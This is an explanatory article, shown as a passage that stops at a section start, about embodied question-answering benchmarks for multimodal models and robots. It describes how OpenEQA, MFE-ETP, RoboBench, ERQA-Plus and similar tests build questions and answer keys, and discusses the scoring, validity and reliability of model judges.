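# Embodied question-answering benchmarks for multimodal models: construction, scoring and validity

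## What an embodied question-answering test is

Embodied question answering (EQA) is the task of answering questions about an environment from the observations of an agent located in it. The agent may be a robot, a simulated robot or a person wearing a camera. An EQA benchmark is a fixed collection of such questions with reference answers. Researchers use these benchmarks mainly to test multimodal models, which take images or video together with text and produce text. The questions cover what the objects in a place are, where they are, the order of events, and what a task such as putting away food requires. Many benchmarks average the results into one score. Whether that score indicates how well the model would run a robot depends on what the test requires the model to do.

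### One question about a kitchen

*OpenEQA* (Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,636 questions about homes, offices and other indoor spaces. For one, the model receives frames from a recorded walk through a home, followed by the question "Is the microwave door propped open?" A person who had watched the recording wrote the reference answer, "No". The model replies in its own words, and a second language model scores the reply from 1 to 5 against the reference.

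Suppose the model replies that the microwave door is open. In the marking instructions in the supplement to *OpenEQA* (2024), a reply of "yes" to "Is it overcast?" gets a 1 when the reference answer is "no". The microwave reply should therefore also get a 1, and "no, it's closed" should get a 5.

To earn that 5 by looking, the model has to find the few frames that show the microwave and then tell whether its door is open. It could also guess. Microwave doors are usually shut, so a model that saw no frames might well answer "no" and get full marks. Studies such as *Answering Without Arriving* (2026) therefore also run the questions without the images, a control called a blind baseline.

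### What makes the test "embodied"

When a question is about an ordinary photograph, the photographer has already chosen the view, and it usually includes whatever the question is about. The original version of EQA did not provide a view chosen this way.

*Embodied Question Answering* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2017), published in 2018 at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, introduced the task. An agent starts at a random place in a simulated house and gets a question such as "What color is the car?" It has no map and sees only through a single forward-facing camera. The car is probably not in view, so the agent has to look for it. To search sensibly, it needs some knowledge of houses, such as that cars tend to be in garages and that people usually reach garages from outside. It can then look for a door to the outside. Once it has seen enough, it stops and answers "orange".

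The agent's body in this experiment is a cylinder one metre high that cannot pass through walls. Each step moves it forward at most 25 centimetres and each turn rotates it nine degrees, so a full rotation takes forty turns. The agent picks its answer from a list of 172 colours, rooms and objects. The first version of the dataset has more than 5,000 questions in over 750 houses. Each question follows one of four templates: which room an object is in, what colour it is, what colour it is in a named room, or what is on, above, below or next to it.

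Even with questions this simple, a wrong answer is hard to interpret. Das and colleagues discuss the question "How many rooms contain chairs?", which takes hundreds of dependent actions to answer. If the agent says 5 and the truth is 4, it may have misread the question, failed to recognise a chair, walked the wrong way or lost count. They therefore measured navigation separately from answering. They started the agent 10, 30 or 50 actions away from the object, and recorded how far from it the agent stopped and whether the agent ever entered the right room. Viewpoint also matters. Several agents that found their own way answered better than the answering module did when it was given the views along the shortest path to the object, which need not end at a good place to see it from.

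Das and colleagues distinguish embodied question answering from answering questions about images or video by whether the model controls what it sees. A model given a photograph cannot decide what to look at next, and a model given a video can only follow a camera route that somebody else fixed in advance. An embodied agent chooses its own route and has to answer from what it sees along the way.

### From exploring a house to reading a recording

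The agents of 2017 had to be trained on the task and performed poorly on anything unfamiliar. *Visual Environment-Interactive Planning for Embodied Complex-Question Answering* (2025) gives this as the reason early questions came from templates. By 2024, general multimodal models trained on vast amounts of internet data could take a set of frames and a freely worded question as input without further training. Majumdar and colleagues rebuilt the task around such models. They define EQA as understanding an environment well enough to answer questions about it in ordinary language, and an agent can reach that understanding in two ways.

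In the **episodic-memory setting**, the model receives recorded observations and only has to answer a question. Each item consists of a question *Q*, a history of observations *H*, and a reference answer *A\** written by a person. The model produces an answer *A* from *Q* and *H*, and is scored on how close *A* is to *A\**. The history contains colour images, depth measurements and the camera's position for each frame, and a model may use as much or as little of this as needed. Some histories are the first 30 seconds of a scan that a person made by walking around with a camera. The others come from a scripted agent that walked more than ten metres through a digital copy of a real building, stopping every metre to turn and look around.

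In the **active setting**, the agent gets no history and must explore to gather its own observations before it answers. The triple becomes (*Q*, *S*, *A\**), where *S* is the starting state of a simulator. The benchmark scores both the agent's answer and the length of its route.

Meta's announcement of the benchmark, *OpenEQA* (2024), gives an everyday example of answering from memory and another of answering by exploring. Someone about to leave the house asks their smart glasses where they left their office badge, and the glasses answer from what they recorded earlier. On the way home, the same person asks a household robot whether there is any fruit left, and the robot goes to look.

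The active setting of OpenEQA is more modest than the fruit example suggests. It has 557 questions, all of which also appear in the episodic-memory setting, and the agent starts from the same spot as the recorded walk. This guarantees that exploring can reach the answer to each question, since the recorded walk reached it. The agent can walk and turn but cannot open a cupboard. The agents that Majumdar and colleagues tested explored without regard to the question. They covered the building by a general rule, then passed the frames to the same models used in the episodic-memory setting. Their scores mostly reflect how well a model reads a longer and messier recording, and are little evidence of whether it would know where to look for fruit. *Explore until Confident*, by Ren, Clark and colleagues, comes closer to the original idea, because the robot uses a vision-language model to guide its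 search and must decide when it is confident enough of the answer to stop.

The episodic-memory setting is not embodied by the 2017 criterion, because the model controls nothing. Das and colleagues would have classed it as video question answering. It is embodied only in its point of view. The frames come from something that moved through the place at roughly human height, most of them are irrelevant to any given question, and some questions depend on where the asker is, such as which room is behind a person sitting on the couch watching television. These features distinguish it from answering questions about a holiday photo, but the word "embodied" implies much more. Readers therefore need to know which of the two settings produced a score before interpreting it.

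Recorded tests now also cover streaming video and a wider range of subjects. *StreamEQA* (2025) contains about 21,000 questions on 156 long videos and ties each question to an exact moment, so a model has to process the video as it arrives. *Extending Embodied Question Answering from Perception to Decision* (2026) describes a move from questions about rooms and routes to questions about handling objects and completing tasks. Some of these questions come from recordings of robots that people steered by remote control.

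### Two jobs inside a robot

A model that does well on such a test could do two quite different jobs in a robot. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2024) compare them in *MFE-ETP*, a benchmark about household tasks.

The first job is **planner**. The team shows the unmodified model what the robot sees and asks for a list of steps, which separate, previously trained skills carry out. One task in *MFE-ETP* is to preserve an apple and a pie on a dinner table by putting them in the freezer. The model has to write its plan using a fixed set of actions, such as "navigate to", "grasp", "open" and "place inside", and each action has conditions. The robot can grasp something only if the thing is within reach and the robot is holding nothing else. A plan to grasp the apple and then grasp the pie is therefore wrong, and so is a plan to put the apple into a freezer that is still closed.

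The model's second job is to serve as the **base of a controller**. The team trains it further on data from robots until it turns images and an instruction into motor commands. The result is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which may never produce any text while it works.

Current systems often use both. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes Google DeepMind's system of July 2026, in which one model observes the room, plans the steps and tracks progress, while a VLA moves the robot's body. *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Google DeepMind's product page for the planning model, adds that the model can hand movement to any given VLA, so the two parts are separable. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents the VLA that the company released in November as its most capable so far. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*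 (2026), describes a pilot on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, where a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. The planning model kept track of the workflow and the VLA controlled the arms and hands.

An EQA score bears more directly on the first job, planning. The test has a model do roughly what a planner does, which is take in images and text and write text. If the model cannot tell the pie from a plate, its plan will be bad. But a planner in a working robot also has to notice when a step has failed and change course, and questions about a finished recording don't test that. The score could be poor evidence about the second job, because further training changes the model, and it is not obvious how much of its skill at answering questions survives or whether the controller uses it. Picking up a bracket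 also takes finger positions and grip forces, which none of OpenEQA's seven question categories covers.

### Two kinds of validity

Testing theory distinguishes two kinds of validity that matter here. **Construct validity** is how well a score reflects the ability it is named after. A "spatial perception" score, for example, should go up because a model perceives space better, not because it has learned which answers are common. **Predictive validity** is how well a score predicts performance on the task that matters, which here is planning and acting.

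A test can measure what it is meant to measure and still fail to predict performance on a related task. For example, a well-made written exam on the rules of the road measures knowledge of those rules. But among twenty learners who have all studied the rules, it will be close to useless for forecasting who can reverse a van into a narrow space without scraping it, because parking depends on something else.

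The example also shows that a test's predictive validity always depends on the outcome being predicted. The same written exam might predict fairly well who yields correctly at an unmarked junction. For EQA, the easiest case is the smart glasses. Majumdar and colleagues present question answering as a useful application as well as a means of evaluation, and for a device whose whole purpose is to tell people where they left their badge, the test and the task are almost the same. For a robot that has to fetch the badge, somebody has to show that correct answers predict successful fetching.

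Conversely, a benchmark score could predict how well a model performs in a robot without measuring the ability the benchmark is named after. Newer and larger models, for example, might do better both at the questions and in robots for reasons unrelated to that ability. The score would still be useful for choosing between models, but the benchmark's name could mislead a team trying to find out why its robot fails.

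### Why researchers test with questions

Question-answering tests are far easier to run than tests on robots. Zhang and colleagues put five open models through *MFE-ETP* on a single consumer graphics card. Automatic marking also removes most of the human labour, which matters because human marking of free answers is slow and expensive. Simulation had the same appeal from the start, and Das and colleagues chose it to avoid the safety, privacy and cost problems of real robots. Still, in *Multimodal Spatial Reasoning in the Large Model Era*, a survey of the wider field, Zheng, Dongfang and colleagues (2025) call for interactive tests that measure navigation and manipulation in real time, which they list separately from question answering.

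Repeatability may matter even more than the savings. Every model that takes OpenEQA's episodic-memory test can use the same recordings, and in the active setting the simulator puts the agent and every object back in the same place each time. Another laboratory can run the test two years later and compare results. Trials on hardware rarely allow this. 凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind tried its November model on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs and tying a bow on a gift box. Someone has to reset such tasks by hand before each new attempt. For the factory pilot, according to 凤凰网, the company did not disclose the number of trials or how long the task took, so outsiders cannot repeat it.

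## How the ability is divided into objects, space and time, and tasks

Zhang and colleagues at Tianjin University designed MFE-ETP in July 2024 to find out what keeps multimodal models from producing correct plans. They listed the abilities they thought a planner needs and wrote separate questions for each. If a robot should have stored an apple and a pie in the freezer but stored only the apple, the planning model may have missed the pie, misidentified it as tableware, or wrongly classified the task as complete. A team can't tell from one overall score which of these problems to fix.

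Their scheme has four capabilities. The first three divide into eight aspects, the smallest units that get a score of their own:

- Object understanding: type and property.
- Spatio-temporal perception: spatial and temporal.
- Task understanding: relevant object, operation knowledge, step sequence and goal.

The fourth capability, embodied reasoning, is the ability to write a complete plan. Zhang and colleagues score it separately from the eight aspects and exclude it from the benchmark's question-answering average.

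### Preserving food, aspect by aspect

Zhang and colleagues explain the scheme with a task they call "preserving food", in which the robot moves the apple and the pie from the dinner table to the freezer. The model may use fourteen actions in its plan. If the robot can't reach the freezer from the table, a correct plan has eleven steps: go to the freezer, open it, go to the apple, grasp it, go to the freezer, place the apple inside, go to the pie, grasp it, go to the freezer, place the pie inside, and close the freezer.

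An object's type is the kind of thing it is, such as a pie or an apple. If the model misses the pie, the robot will leave it on the table. If the model mistakes a decorative candle for an apple, the robot will carry out a well-formed plan on the wrong object, which Zhang and colleagues point out can also be unsafe.

Properties are either physical, such as colour and shape, or functional. Zhang and colleagues define nine functional properties. An object can be breakable, cookable, grabbable, openable, sliceable or toggleable (able to switch between fixed states, as a light bulb does), or it can be a cleaning tool, a slicing tool or a water source. Most of the definitions are based on ordinary human use. An object is sliceable if a person could easily cut it with a knife, and a slicing tool if it can slice an apple, so a razor counts. In the freezer task, a model that fails to identify the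 pie as grabbable will leave it out of the plan, and one that fails to identify the freezer as openable will omit the second and last steps.

These functional properties describe what a kind of object allows, but not its current state. Every freezer is openable, but the "open" action works only on something closed. If someone has left the freezer door open, the eleven-step plan fails at its second step, even though the model had all the relevant properties right.

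The spatial aspect covers distance, geometry, direction and relative position. Zhang and colleagues write of five spatial relations but name four: inside, on top, under and next to. They split "next to" into front, back, left and right. Distance matters most for the freezer plan, because the robot may go to something only if it is out of reach and may grasp it only if it is within reach. A model that underestimates the distance to the table therefore leaves out a necessary step, and a model that overestimates it adds a forbidden one. OpenAI's GPT-4V, one of the six models in the study, made both mistakes. It also often confused left and right, which wouldn't affect this plan but would make it fail if the robot had to preserve only the rightmost food on the table.

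The temporal aspect combines two different skills. The first is predicting what an action changes. For example, the freezer is still open after the robot has put the apple away, and a model that loses track of this may write a second "open" step, which the robot can't carry out. The second is putting pictures from a task in progress into the right order. A mistake here would probably not affect the written plan, because the example planning prompt that Zhang and colleagues print has a single image of the robot's current view, before anything has happened, so there is no sequence to put in order. The skill would matter for a robot that had to work out, halfway through a task, what it had already done.

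With the relevant-object aspect, the questions move from perception to the task. The model has to pick out the objects in view that the task involves, which are the two foods and the freezer. If it includes the plates, the robot will put them in the freezer too. If it chooses a cupboard instead of the freezer, the food will spoil even if the robot carries out every step.

Operation knowledge means knowing which actions go with an object. For a freezer, these are open, place inside and close. A model that chose "place on top" would again produce a plan the robot could carry out, but the apple would end up on the lid instead of inside.

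The step sequence is the order of those actions. The model can't read this order off the listed conditions. The conditions for "place inside" require the robot to be holding the object and able to reach the container, but they don't require the container's door to be open. The model has to know already that an apple won't go into a closed freezer.

The last aspect, goal, is recognising whether the robot has achieved what the task required. In a written plan, a mistake here makes the list end too early. A plan that stops once the apple is in the freezer has six steps, and one that stops without dealing with the door has ten. During an actual run, the robot could also make the opposite mistake and keep looking for food after it had finished.

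Some whole-plan tests give only a general description, such as "preserving food". The others, like the one about the rightmost food, emphasize one of the three lower capabilities to test how the model handles it while planning. People mark each plan as acceptable or not.

### The assumption behind the scheme

Zhang and colleagues present the capabilities they test as a stack. They call correct object recognition a fundamental requirement for planning, describe spatio-temporal perception as building on it, and place task understanding above both as more abstract. This assumes that a plan can be right only by luck if a lower ability fails. It also assumes that a question aimed at one ability mainly measures that ability, so a low score shows which ability is weak. They treat the lower abilities as necessary but not sufficient, and test whole plans as well, because long tasks with vague descriptions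 also require the model to combine all these abilities.

The first assumption has reasonable support from other benchmarks. In *BEAR*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sorted the mistakes that OpenAI's GPT-4o made across fourteen skills and attributed 54.8 per cent to perception, 22.4 per cent to reasoning and the rest to a mixture. The overall split partly reflects the choice of questions, since six of the fourteen skills consist of pointing at things or drawing boxes around them. But perceptual errors also outnumbered reasoning errors in the questions about spatial reasoning and planning. The most common error in the planning questions was detecting movement without recognising the action.

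*Extending Embodied Question Answering from Perception to Decision* describes a training experiment on the same point. The researchers trained a model on four kinds of data, about static scenes, spatial relations, the course of tasks, and decisions, then retrained it with one kind left out at a time. On decisions about what to do next, the model scored 69.9 out of 100 with all four kinds, 60.1 without the spatial data, and 58.3 without the task data. Leaving out the decision data did not lower the scores on static scenes or depth. So the higher abilities in the stack mostly depended on the lower ones, as expected.

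Removing the static-scene data, used to teach the lowest layer of the ability, made little difference, and the decision score was still 67.4. This doesn't necessarily count against object understanding as the foundation, because the starting model already scored 70.5 on static scenes before any of this training and so had less to learn there. The experiment shows which training data helped with decisions, but not how a given model's plan is affected when it fails to recognise an object.

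Higher layers can also help lower ones, which is a problem for the second assumption. Yang and Fernando (2026) describe the categories in *ERQA-Plus* as hierarchical, with perception at the bottom, but add that common sense influences every stage and that the influence runs in both directions. For example, a brown disc on a dinner table is more likely to be a pie if the task is to preserve food. MFE-ETP gives models this kind of hint. In the example that Zhang and colleagues print, the prompt for an object-type question includes the task description. A model could therefore get the type right partly because it understands the task, and the score for the bottom layer would then partly measure the top one. Only the pattern of scores can show how far the parts can be measured separately.

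### How later benchmarks divide the same ground

Some later teams divided the ability by the stages of a robot's job. *RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the common split between a planning model, which it calls the "embodied brain", and a controller. It divides the planning model's work into five dimensions: understanding the instruction, perceiving the scene, planning, working out where and how to act on things, and diagnosing failures. These contain 14 capabilities and 25 tasks. Luo and colleagues chose this division because, in their view, earlier benchmarks tended to test perception, planning or error diagnosis in isolation.

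Much of MFE-ETP fits into one of RoboBench's five abilities, perception, which RoboBench divides into questions about the robot, the objects, the scene and the task. RoboBench counts picking out the objects an instruction refers to as perception, while MFE-ETP places its similar relevant-object aspect two levels up, in task understanding. RoboBench also treats working out what the user wants as a separate ability, which MFE-ETP leaves inside its planning tasks. Luo and colleagues pair explicit instructions such as "Retrieve a drink" with implicit ones such as "I'm thirsty", keeping the images and the reference plans the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did best on the explicit version, dropped from 79.9 to 61.4 on the implicit one. Such a large drop from a change of wording is a good reason to score the two separately.

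EQA-Decision, the benchmark from *Extending Embodied Question Answering from Perception to Decision*, also progresses from seeing to acting. Its four modules cover static scenes, spatial understanding, the course of a task and instant decisions. They are divided into nine sub-tasks, but the test reports six scores. The researchers criticized earlier datasets for describing only what is visible and leaving out decisions made while the situation is changing, so they added two kinds of question. The first kind is about how far along a task is. The second uses a frame from between two annotated steps no more than five seconds apart and asks what the robot should do next. MFE-ETP's step-sequence questions are about the order of a whole task, so a model could answer them from general knowledge of freezers. To answer a question about the next move at a given moment, the model has to see how far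 the robot has got.

*RynnBrain* (Dang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) bases its division on location. Its benchmark, RynnBrain-Bench, from Alibaba's DAMO Academy, has four parts with 21 sub-capabilities. Object cognition covers counting and nine attributes, including an object's current state, which the functional properties of MFE-ETP omit. Spatial cognition distinguishes how the robot has turned or moved from the layout of the room, which stays the same whatever the robot does. In the other two parts, the model gives coordinates. For "grounding", it picks a video frame that shows a described object and draws a box around the object. For "pointing", it marks an area, a path of movement or the place to touch. The benchmark has no questions about the order of steps or whether a goal is met, and Dang and colleagues test planning separately. They divide the ability this way because existing benchmarks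 either name objects in words or require points in a single image, while a robot has to find an exact spot in everything it has seen.

Yang and Fernando's ERQA-Plus divides the ability into five kinds of reasoning: perceptual, action-centric, social, navigational and commonsense. They argue that existing tests give too little control over which reasoning a question requires, so it is hard to tell real reasoning about a scene from pattern matching. Action-centric reasoning covers recognising an action, inferring the intention behind it and following a procedure. Social reasoning covers where people are looking and who has which role in a joint task, and MFE-ETP has no corresponding category. Of the 1,766 questions in ERQA-Plus, 960 are perceptual and only 15 are social, so one more correct answer raises the social score by almost seven percentage points.

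The table sorts the parts of each scheme under the three headings of MFE-ETP, as far as they fit.

| Benchmark | Objects | Space and time | Tasks | Outside the three headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFE-ETP | type, property | spatial, temporal | relevant object, operation knowledge, step sequence, goal | whole plans |
| RoboBench | object-centred perception | scene-centred perception | task-centred perception, planning | instructions, robot type and view, where and how to act, failure analysis |
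| RynnBrain-Bench | object cognition | spatial cognition | none | grounding, pointing |
| ERQA-Plus | object reasoning | spatial and temporal reasoning | procedural reasoning | actions and intentions, social roles, navigation, common sense |
| EQA-Decision | existence and state, counting and location | depth and direction, progress | planning of sub-tasks, state tracking | grounding, affordance, instant decision |

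The schemes differ more than the columns show, and their categories can overlap. For example, a question about which of several things on a counter could slice an apple tests an object property in MFE-ETP but would count towards perception in RoboBench. In ERQA-Plus it could go under object reasoning, which includes functional attributes, or under common sense, which includes the intended use of objects. A model's "object" scores on different benchmarks therefore can't be compared, even if the tests are equally hard.

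All these teams derived their categories from an account of what a robot has to do. Qi and colleagues, for example, analysed large collections of household activities and added ideas about how people carry out tasks. None of the teams describes grouping questions by which ones models tend to get right or wrong together. The categories are hypotheses about how the ability is divided, and some closely match the designers' other work. For example, Dang and colleagues trained the RynnBrain family of models to output the boxes, points and paths that RynnBrain-Bench scores.

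### What the three parts leave out

The most obvious gap in MFE-ETP is that it does not cover where to grasp an object. A plan step such as "grasp the pie" names only the object. That is enough for a planner, since separate skills do the gripping, but the omission is more serious if the model is to become the base of a vision-language-action model.

Four of the later benchmarks test understanding of the actions an object allows, such as pulling a handle, usually under the name "affordance". Qi and colleagues use the example of rinsing a cup to show its role in a task. The model has to work out that the next step is to approach the tap, find the way there, draw a box around the tap, point to its handle, and choose the movement that turns it on. EQA-Decision includes affordance among its sub-tasks. RoboBench has questions on contact points, on paths of movement such as that of an opening drawer,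 and on where a mobile robot should stand. The model answers these by choosing among points or paths drawn in the scene, whereas in RynnBrain-Bench it has to produce the coordinates unaided and gets zero if it picks a frame where the target isn't visible.

MFE-ETP also covers little about the robot's own body. The planning prompt describes a humanoid robot with two arms but allows it to grasp an object only when it is holding nothing, so it has to make two trips for an apple and a pie. Luo and colleagues ask models to identify the type of robot shown and the camera view, and they set planning tasks for robots with one arm, two arms or wheels. The best of 18 models scored 53.6 on identifying the camera view, compared with 79.1 for people.

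*ECBench* (Dang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark with the same first author as RynnBrain, also includes questions about the robot itself. The paper criticizes tests such as OpenEQA for asking about scenes only in the third person. Seven of ECBench's thirty abilities cover where the robot has been, how far away and in what direction things are from it now, and what would happen if it moved. Four more concern changes in the scene. One question is what was on a screen before the robot turned to face a whiteboard. To answer it, the model has to connect the robot's movement with a change in the room.

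The goal questions in MFE-ETP cover whether the robot has succeeded, but not why it failed. RoboBench's main addition is failure diagnosis. Luo and colleagues compare their benchmark with twelve others and report that only two of those cover it. They distinguish planning mistakes, such as a missing step or a wrong object, from execution mistakes, such as a gripper that closes slightly off target or lets go too soon. Execution mistakes are far harder to diagnose. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score on planning mistakes, 80.7, but scored 25.2 on execution mistakes. The best score on execution mistakes was 43.7, from RoboBrain 2.5, a much smaller model trained for robotics. People with a background in robotics scored 80.7 on planning mistakes and 47.3 on execution mistakes.

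Luo and colleagues attribute this to the fine distinctions involved, for instance between a gripper in the wrong place and one in the right place at the wrong angle. Another possible reason is that some of the evidence isn't in the pictures. A force sensor would directly register a grip that was too weak, while a camera might show only the dropped object. None of these benchmarks tests force or contact, because their questions consist of images or video with text. *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, an October survey by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), lists force, touch and the robot's sense of its own position among the normal inputs of a robotic system. Questions about an object's material or surface come closest, but they test what a model expects contact to be like, not whether it would notice an object slipping.

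Chen and colleagues look for gaps differently, by describing an agent's work as a loop of five functions: perceiving, anticipating what an action will do, planning, acting, and verifying the result. Of the 64 benchmarks they examined, only five explicitly assess anticipation and three assess verification. MFE-ETP does better here than its age would suggest, since it asks about the effects of actions and whether a goal is met. However, verification in Chen and colleagues' sense must also influence what the agent does next, for example by making it try again, and in MFE-ETP the model's answer doesn't lead to any further action.

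The same limitation explains the last gap, which is that no scheme in the table scores a model on deciding when to look again. Even the "instant decisions" in EQA-Decision are answers about frames from existing recordings, so a model can't ask for a better view. In RynnBrain-Bench the model chooses which frame to use, which amounts to searching its memory, but it doesn't control what that memory contains. Some ECBench questions refer to things ambiguously or to things that aren't there, and a good answer has to recognise the problem. This tests part of knowing when one has seen too little, but only tests in the active setting can also include going to look.

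Zhang and colleagues still see an advantage in planning every step ahead. But because this is so hard for current models, they suggest closed-loop testing, in which each action changes what the model sees next, as a possible compromise. Their planning format shows why this feedback matters. Under their prompt, the model has to consider relevant objects outside the current view, which may well include a freezer, and it can't determine whether the freezer door is open. They criticize GPT-4V for sometimes writing conditional steps that were difficult to carry out, and for sometimes assuming a fact when the information was unclear. The fourteen actions don't include taking another look, so a model has few other options when the state of the freezer door is unclear.

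## How the questions and correct answers are made

Benchmark teams produce pictures, questions about them and answer keys in four main ways, each with a different source for the correct answers: a person's judgement, a 3D record of the room, a language model's output, or a recording of what a robot did. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so errors from each method affect the scores.

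### People annotate frames

Zhang and colleagues began MFE-ETP with two collections of simulated housework, BEHAVIOR-100 and VirtualHome. BEHAVIOR-100 contains 100 everyday activities, in a mix that resembles the American Time Use Survey. VirtualHome represents each activity as a program, a list of actions for a simulated character to carry out. The researchers reduced the tasks in both collections to 20 types, such as laundry, packing and appliance care, and made 100 household tasks from them.

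BEHAVIOR-100 came with videos, so the team picked frames from those. VirtualHome had none, so they wrote a program for each task, ran it in the simulator and captured the frames. For every task they chose frames that show all the starting conditions, plus others from later moments. They then annotated the frames by hand and wrote the questions. They combined 156 task descriptions with instructions for the separate aspects, which gave 1,184 cases, including 270 planning tasks.

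To answer the questions, models name objects in their own words, choose one option for spatial relations, and may choose several for an object's properties. They also put shuffled frames in order and answer yes-or-no questions about whether the goal has been reached.

Answers about the order of frames are more reliable than answers about object properties. The recording fixes the frame order, so the annotator has nothing to judge, whereas properties depend on how the annotator reads a one-line definition. For instance, an object is cookable if it "can be cooked", and one of the examples is a biscuit. A model could reasonably answer that a biscuit isn't cookable because it is already baked, but it would probably be marked wrong. The paper doesn't describe a second person checking the answers.

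The pictures are a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues attributed GPT-4V's wrong answers about objects to the model's limits, poor viewpoints and low resolution. Some objects were hard to recognise even from the best viewpoint they could get. They don't report how many errors had each cause, and they give results for six models but no people. GPT-4V's 34.9 per cent on object type could therefore mean that it is bad at recognising objects, or that many of the objects were unrecognisable in the pictures. Real robots also get poor views, but they can move closer. This uncertainty weakens one of the paper's main conclusions, that recognising object types is a major obstacle to planning.

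The team also concedes that its findings may apply less well to real homes because the test environments are virtual. A rendered pie may not look much like the pies in the photographs a model learned from, so a model could fail on rendered pies but do fine on photographed ones.

### A program reads the answers from a 3D record

Software can write questions without anyone looking at the images if it has a record of where everything is. *EmbSpatial-Bench* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses such records from Matterport3D and ScanNet, which are collections of scans of real interiors, and from AI2-THOR, a simulator. The team took images from random viewpoints in the scans and after each sub-goal of household tasks in AI2-THOR.

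One of their questions is about a curtain and some shelves. The process runs as follows:

1. The program uses the camera's position and the objects' 3D coordinates to work out a rectangle around each object in the image.
2. It compares objects whose rectangles don't overlap. If the curtain's whole rectangle is to the left of the shelves' rectangle, it records that the curtain is left of the shelves. The other directions work the same way. For distance, it compares the average depth inside the rectangles.
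3. It fills in one of five templates for direction, such as "How are curtain and shelves positioned in relation to each other in the image?" The recorded relation becomes the correct option, and unrelated relations become the wrong ones. For distance, the model has to pick the nearest or farthest of several objects.
4. It drops objects whose rectangles are under 50 pixels on a side or more than half the width or height of the image.
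5. People check every remaining question. They discard it if an object is unclear or not unique, if the stated relation is wrong, or if a wrong option is actually right.

This process produced 3,640 questions on 2,181 images, covering six relations: above, below, left, right, close and far. People answered 90.3 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 49.1 per cent for the best model at the time, Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max.

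The main advantage is that the correct answers come from measurements, so they can't be skewed by what a language model has learned about where curtains usually hang. But the measurements only approximate what the words mean. For example, a rectangle around a chair also includes the wall visible between its legs, which makes the chair seem further away than it is.

Options marked wrong can also be true. One printed question about a television and a clock includes the option "The television is outside the clock", and the question about the curtain includes "The curtain is out of the shelves". Both statements are odd English but literally correct, and human checkers who were meant to catch such options left them in. Most test-takers will understand what is being asked, but the questions still partly test whether they can guess which true statement the template's designer wanted.

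Another weakness is that the questions are so similar that a model can learn their format. Du and colleagues generated 25,000 training questions with the same pipeline, using different Matterport3D rooms, and trained a small model called MiniGPT-v2 on them along with an object-locating task. When they counted the option the model rated most probable as its answer, its score rose from 43.9 per cent before training to 78.1 per cent after. The gain was 34 points in Matterport3D, 32 in AI2-THOR and 37 in ScanNet, so the model hadn't just memorised one collection's rooms. But the questions in all three use the same templates, relations and rules. When the model had to write out its choice, its score rose only from 23.9 to 33.0 per cent. It probably learned something about both space and the test, but these results don't show how much of the gain came from each.

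Results from the RynnBrain project raise the same doubt. Dang and colleagues made over a million spatial training questions by filling templates with measurements from 3D reconstructions of rooms. Their benchmark uses the same kind of indoor video and the same annotation process as their training data. On its spatial part, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 59.9, while the Qwen model they started from scored 35.0. On ERQA, a Google DeepMind benchmark, they scored 46.8 and 44.8. A smaller gain was to be expected because ERQA also covers other abilities, but a gain of only two points, compared with 25, suggests that much of the improvement is specific to the style of question the model was trained on.

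### One model writes and another judges

Yang and Fernando used language models for most of the work on ERQA-Plus. They started with 711 images, 630 from ERQA and 81 from ScanNet and COIN, a collection of instructional videos. They made 1,766 questions from these images.

OpenAI's GPT-4o receives one or more images and the definitions of the reasoning types. It generates two to five questions, each with four options, the letter of the correct option and a short explanation. The correct answer is therefore initially based on GPT-4o's interpretation of the images.

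Google's Gemini 3 Pro then judges the result. Its instructions cover five points:

- whether the question depends on the image and takes real reasoning;
- whether exactly one option is right and the options are clearly distinct;
- whether the proposed answer matches the picture;
- whether any claims about distance, viewpoint or hidden objects are correct;
- whether the question is useful for training or testing.

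Gemini scores each question from 0 to 10 and gives a brief reason and a list of faults. A 9 or 10 means the question is clear and correct, a 5 or 6 means it has obvious flaws, and a 3 or 4 means it has faults such as a wrong answer. GPT-4o uses this assessment to rewrite the question, the options or the answer, and Gemini scores the new version. The cycle can repeat for up to a set number of rounds.

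Yang and Fernando don't report the pass mark or the share of questions they rejected. They show that, in a sample of 300, fewer questions needed revision after each round and Gemini's scores rose. This is weak evidence of quality, since repeatedly rewriting questions to fix problems Gemini flags should raise Gemini's scores.

They also had people score the same 300 questions, which is a much better test. Gemini's scores had a correlation of 0.42 with the human ones, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so they account for about 18 per cent of the variation in the human scores (0.42 squared). The correlation for Qwen3-VL-32B, the other judge they tried, was only 0.18. They conclude that such judges aren't good enough to work alone.

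In one of their printed examples, GPT-4o wrote a question asking which block was furthest from a robot arm and gave red as the answer. Gemini identified a white block that was further away and scored the question 3. GPT-4o then changed the question to ask which block was closest to the bottom-left corner of the platform, with white as the answer, and Gemini scored it 10. The new answer is correct, but the question, still classed as spatial reasoning, is probably easier. The original required judging distances from the robot in depth, while a model can more or less read the new answer off the flat image.

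Rewriting the text of a question can't fix problems with its images. Another question was about what happens to some candies over a series of frames, but the frames were in the wrong order. GPT-4o revised the question twice, and the score stayed at 3.

Gemini also approved some doubtful questions. It gave an 8 to one about the order in which to build a block structure, while noting that two of the four options were physically possible. Yang and Fernando include it among their high-quality examples. It gave a 9 to a question about a weightlifter gripping a barbell on the floor, where the key is "snatching". Three of the tested models answered "deadlifting" and lost the mark. Gemini's argument for the snatch was the wide grip, which is a reasonable clue, but both lifts start from the floor and a still image can't settle which one is coming. (GPT-4o's instructions state that the images come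 from a robot gripper's camera, which is hard to square with a weightlifter.)

Errors that both models share are harder to spot. GPT-4o wrote that a small second tap in a kitchen was for filtered water, and Gemini gave the question a 10. The guess is sensible, but nobody checked what the tap was for. Large models are trained on much the same internet material, so two of them can agree because they share an assumption. The tested models may well share it too, and a high score would then partly measure how conventional their guesses are.

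### Robot recordings become questions

RoboBench has 6,092 questions. Luo and colleagues built it mostly from public and in-house recordings of real robots, because they wanted to avoid simulated scenes and ordinary photographs.

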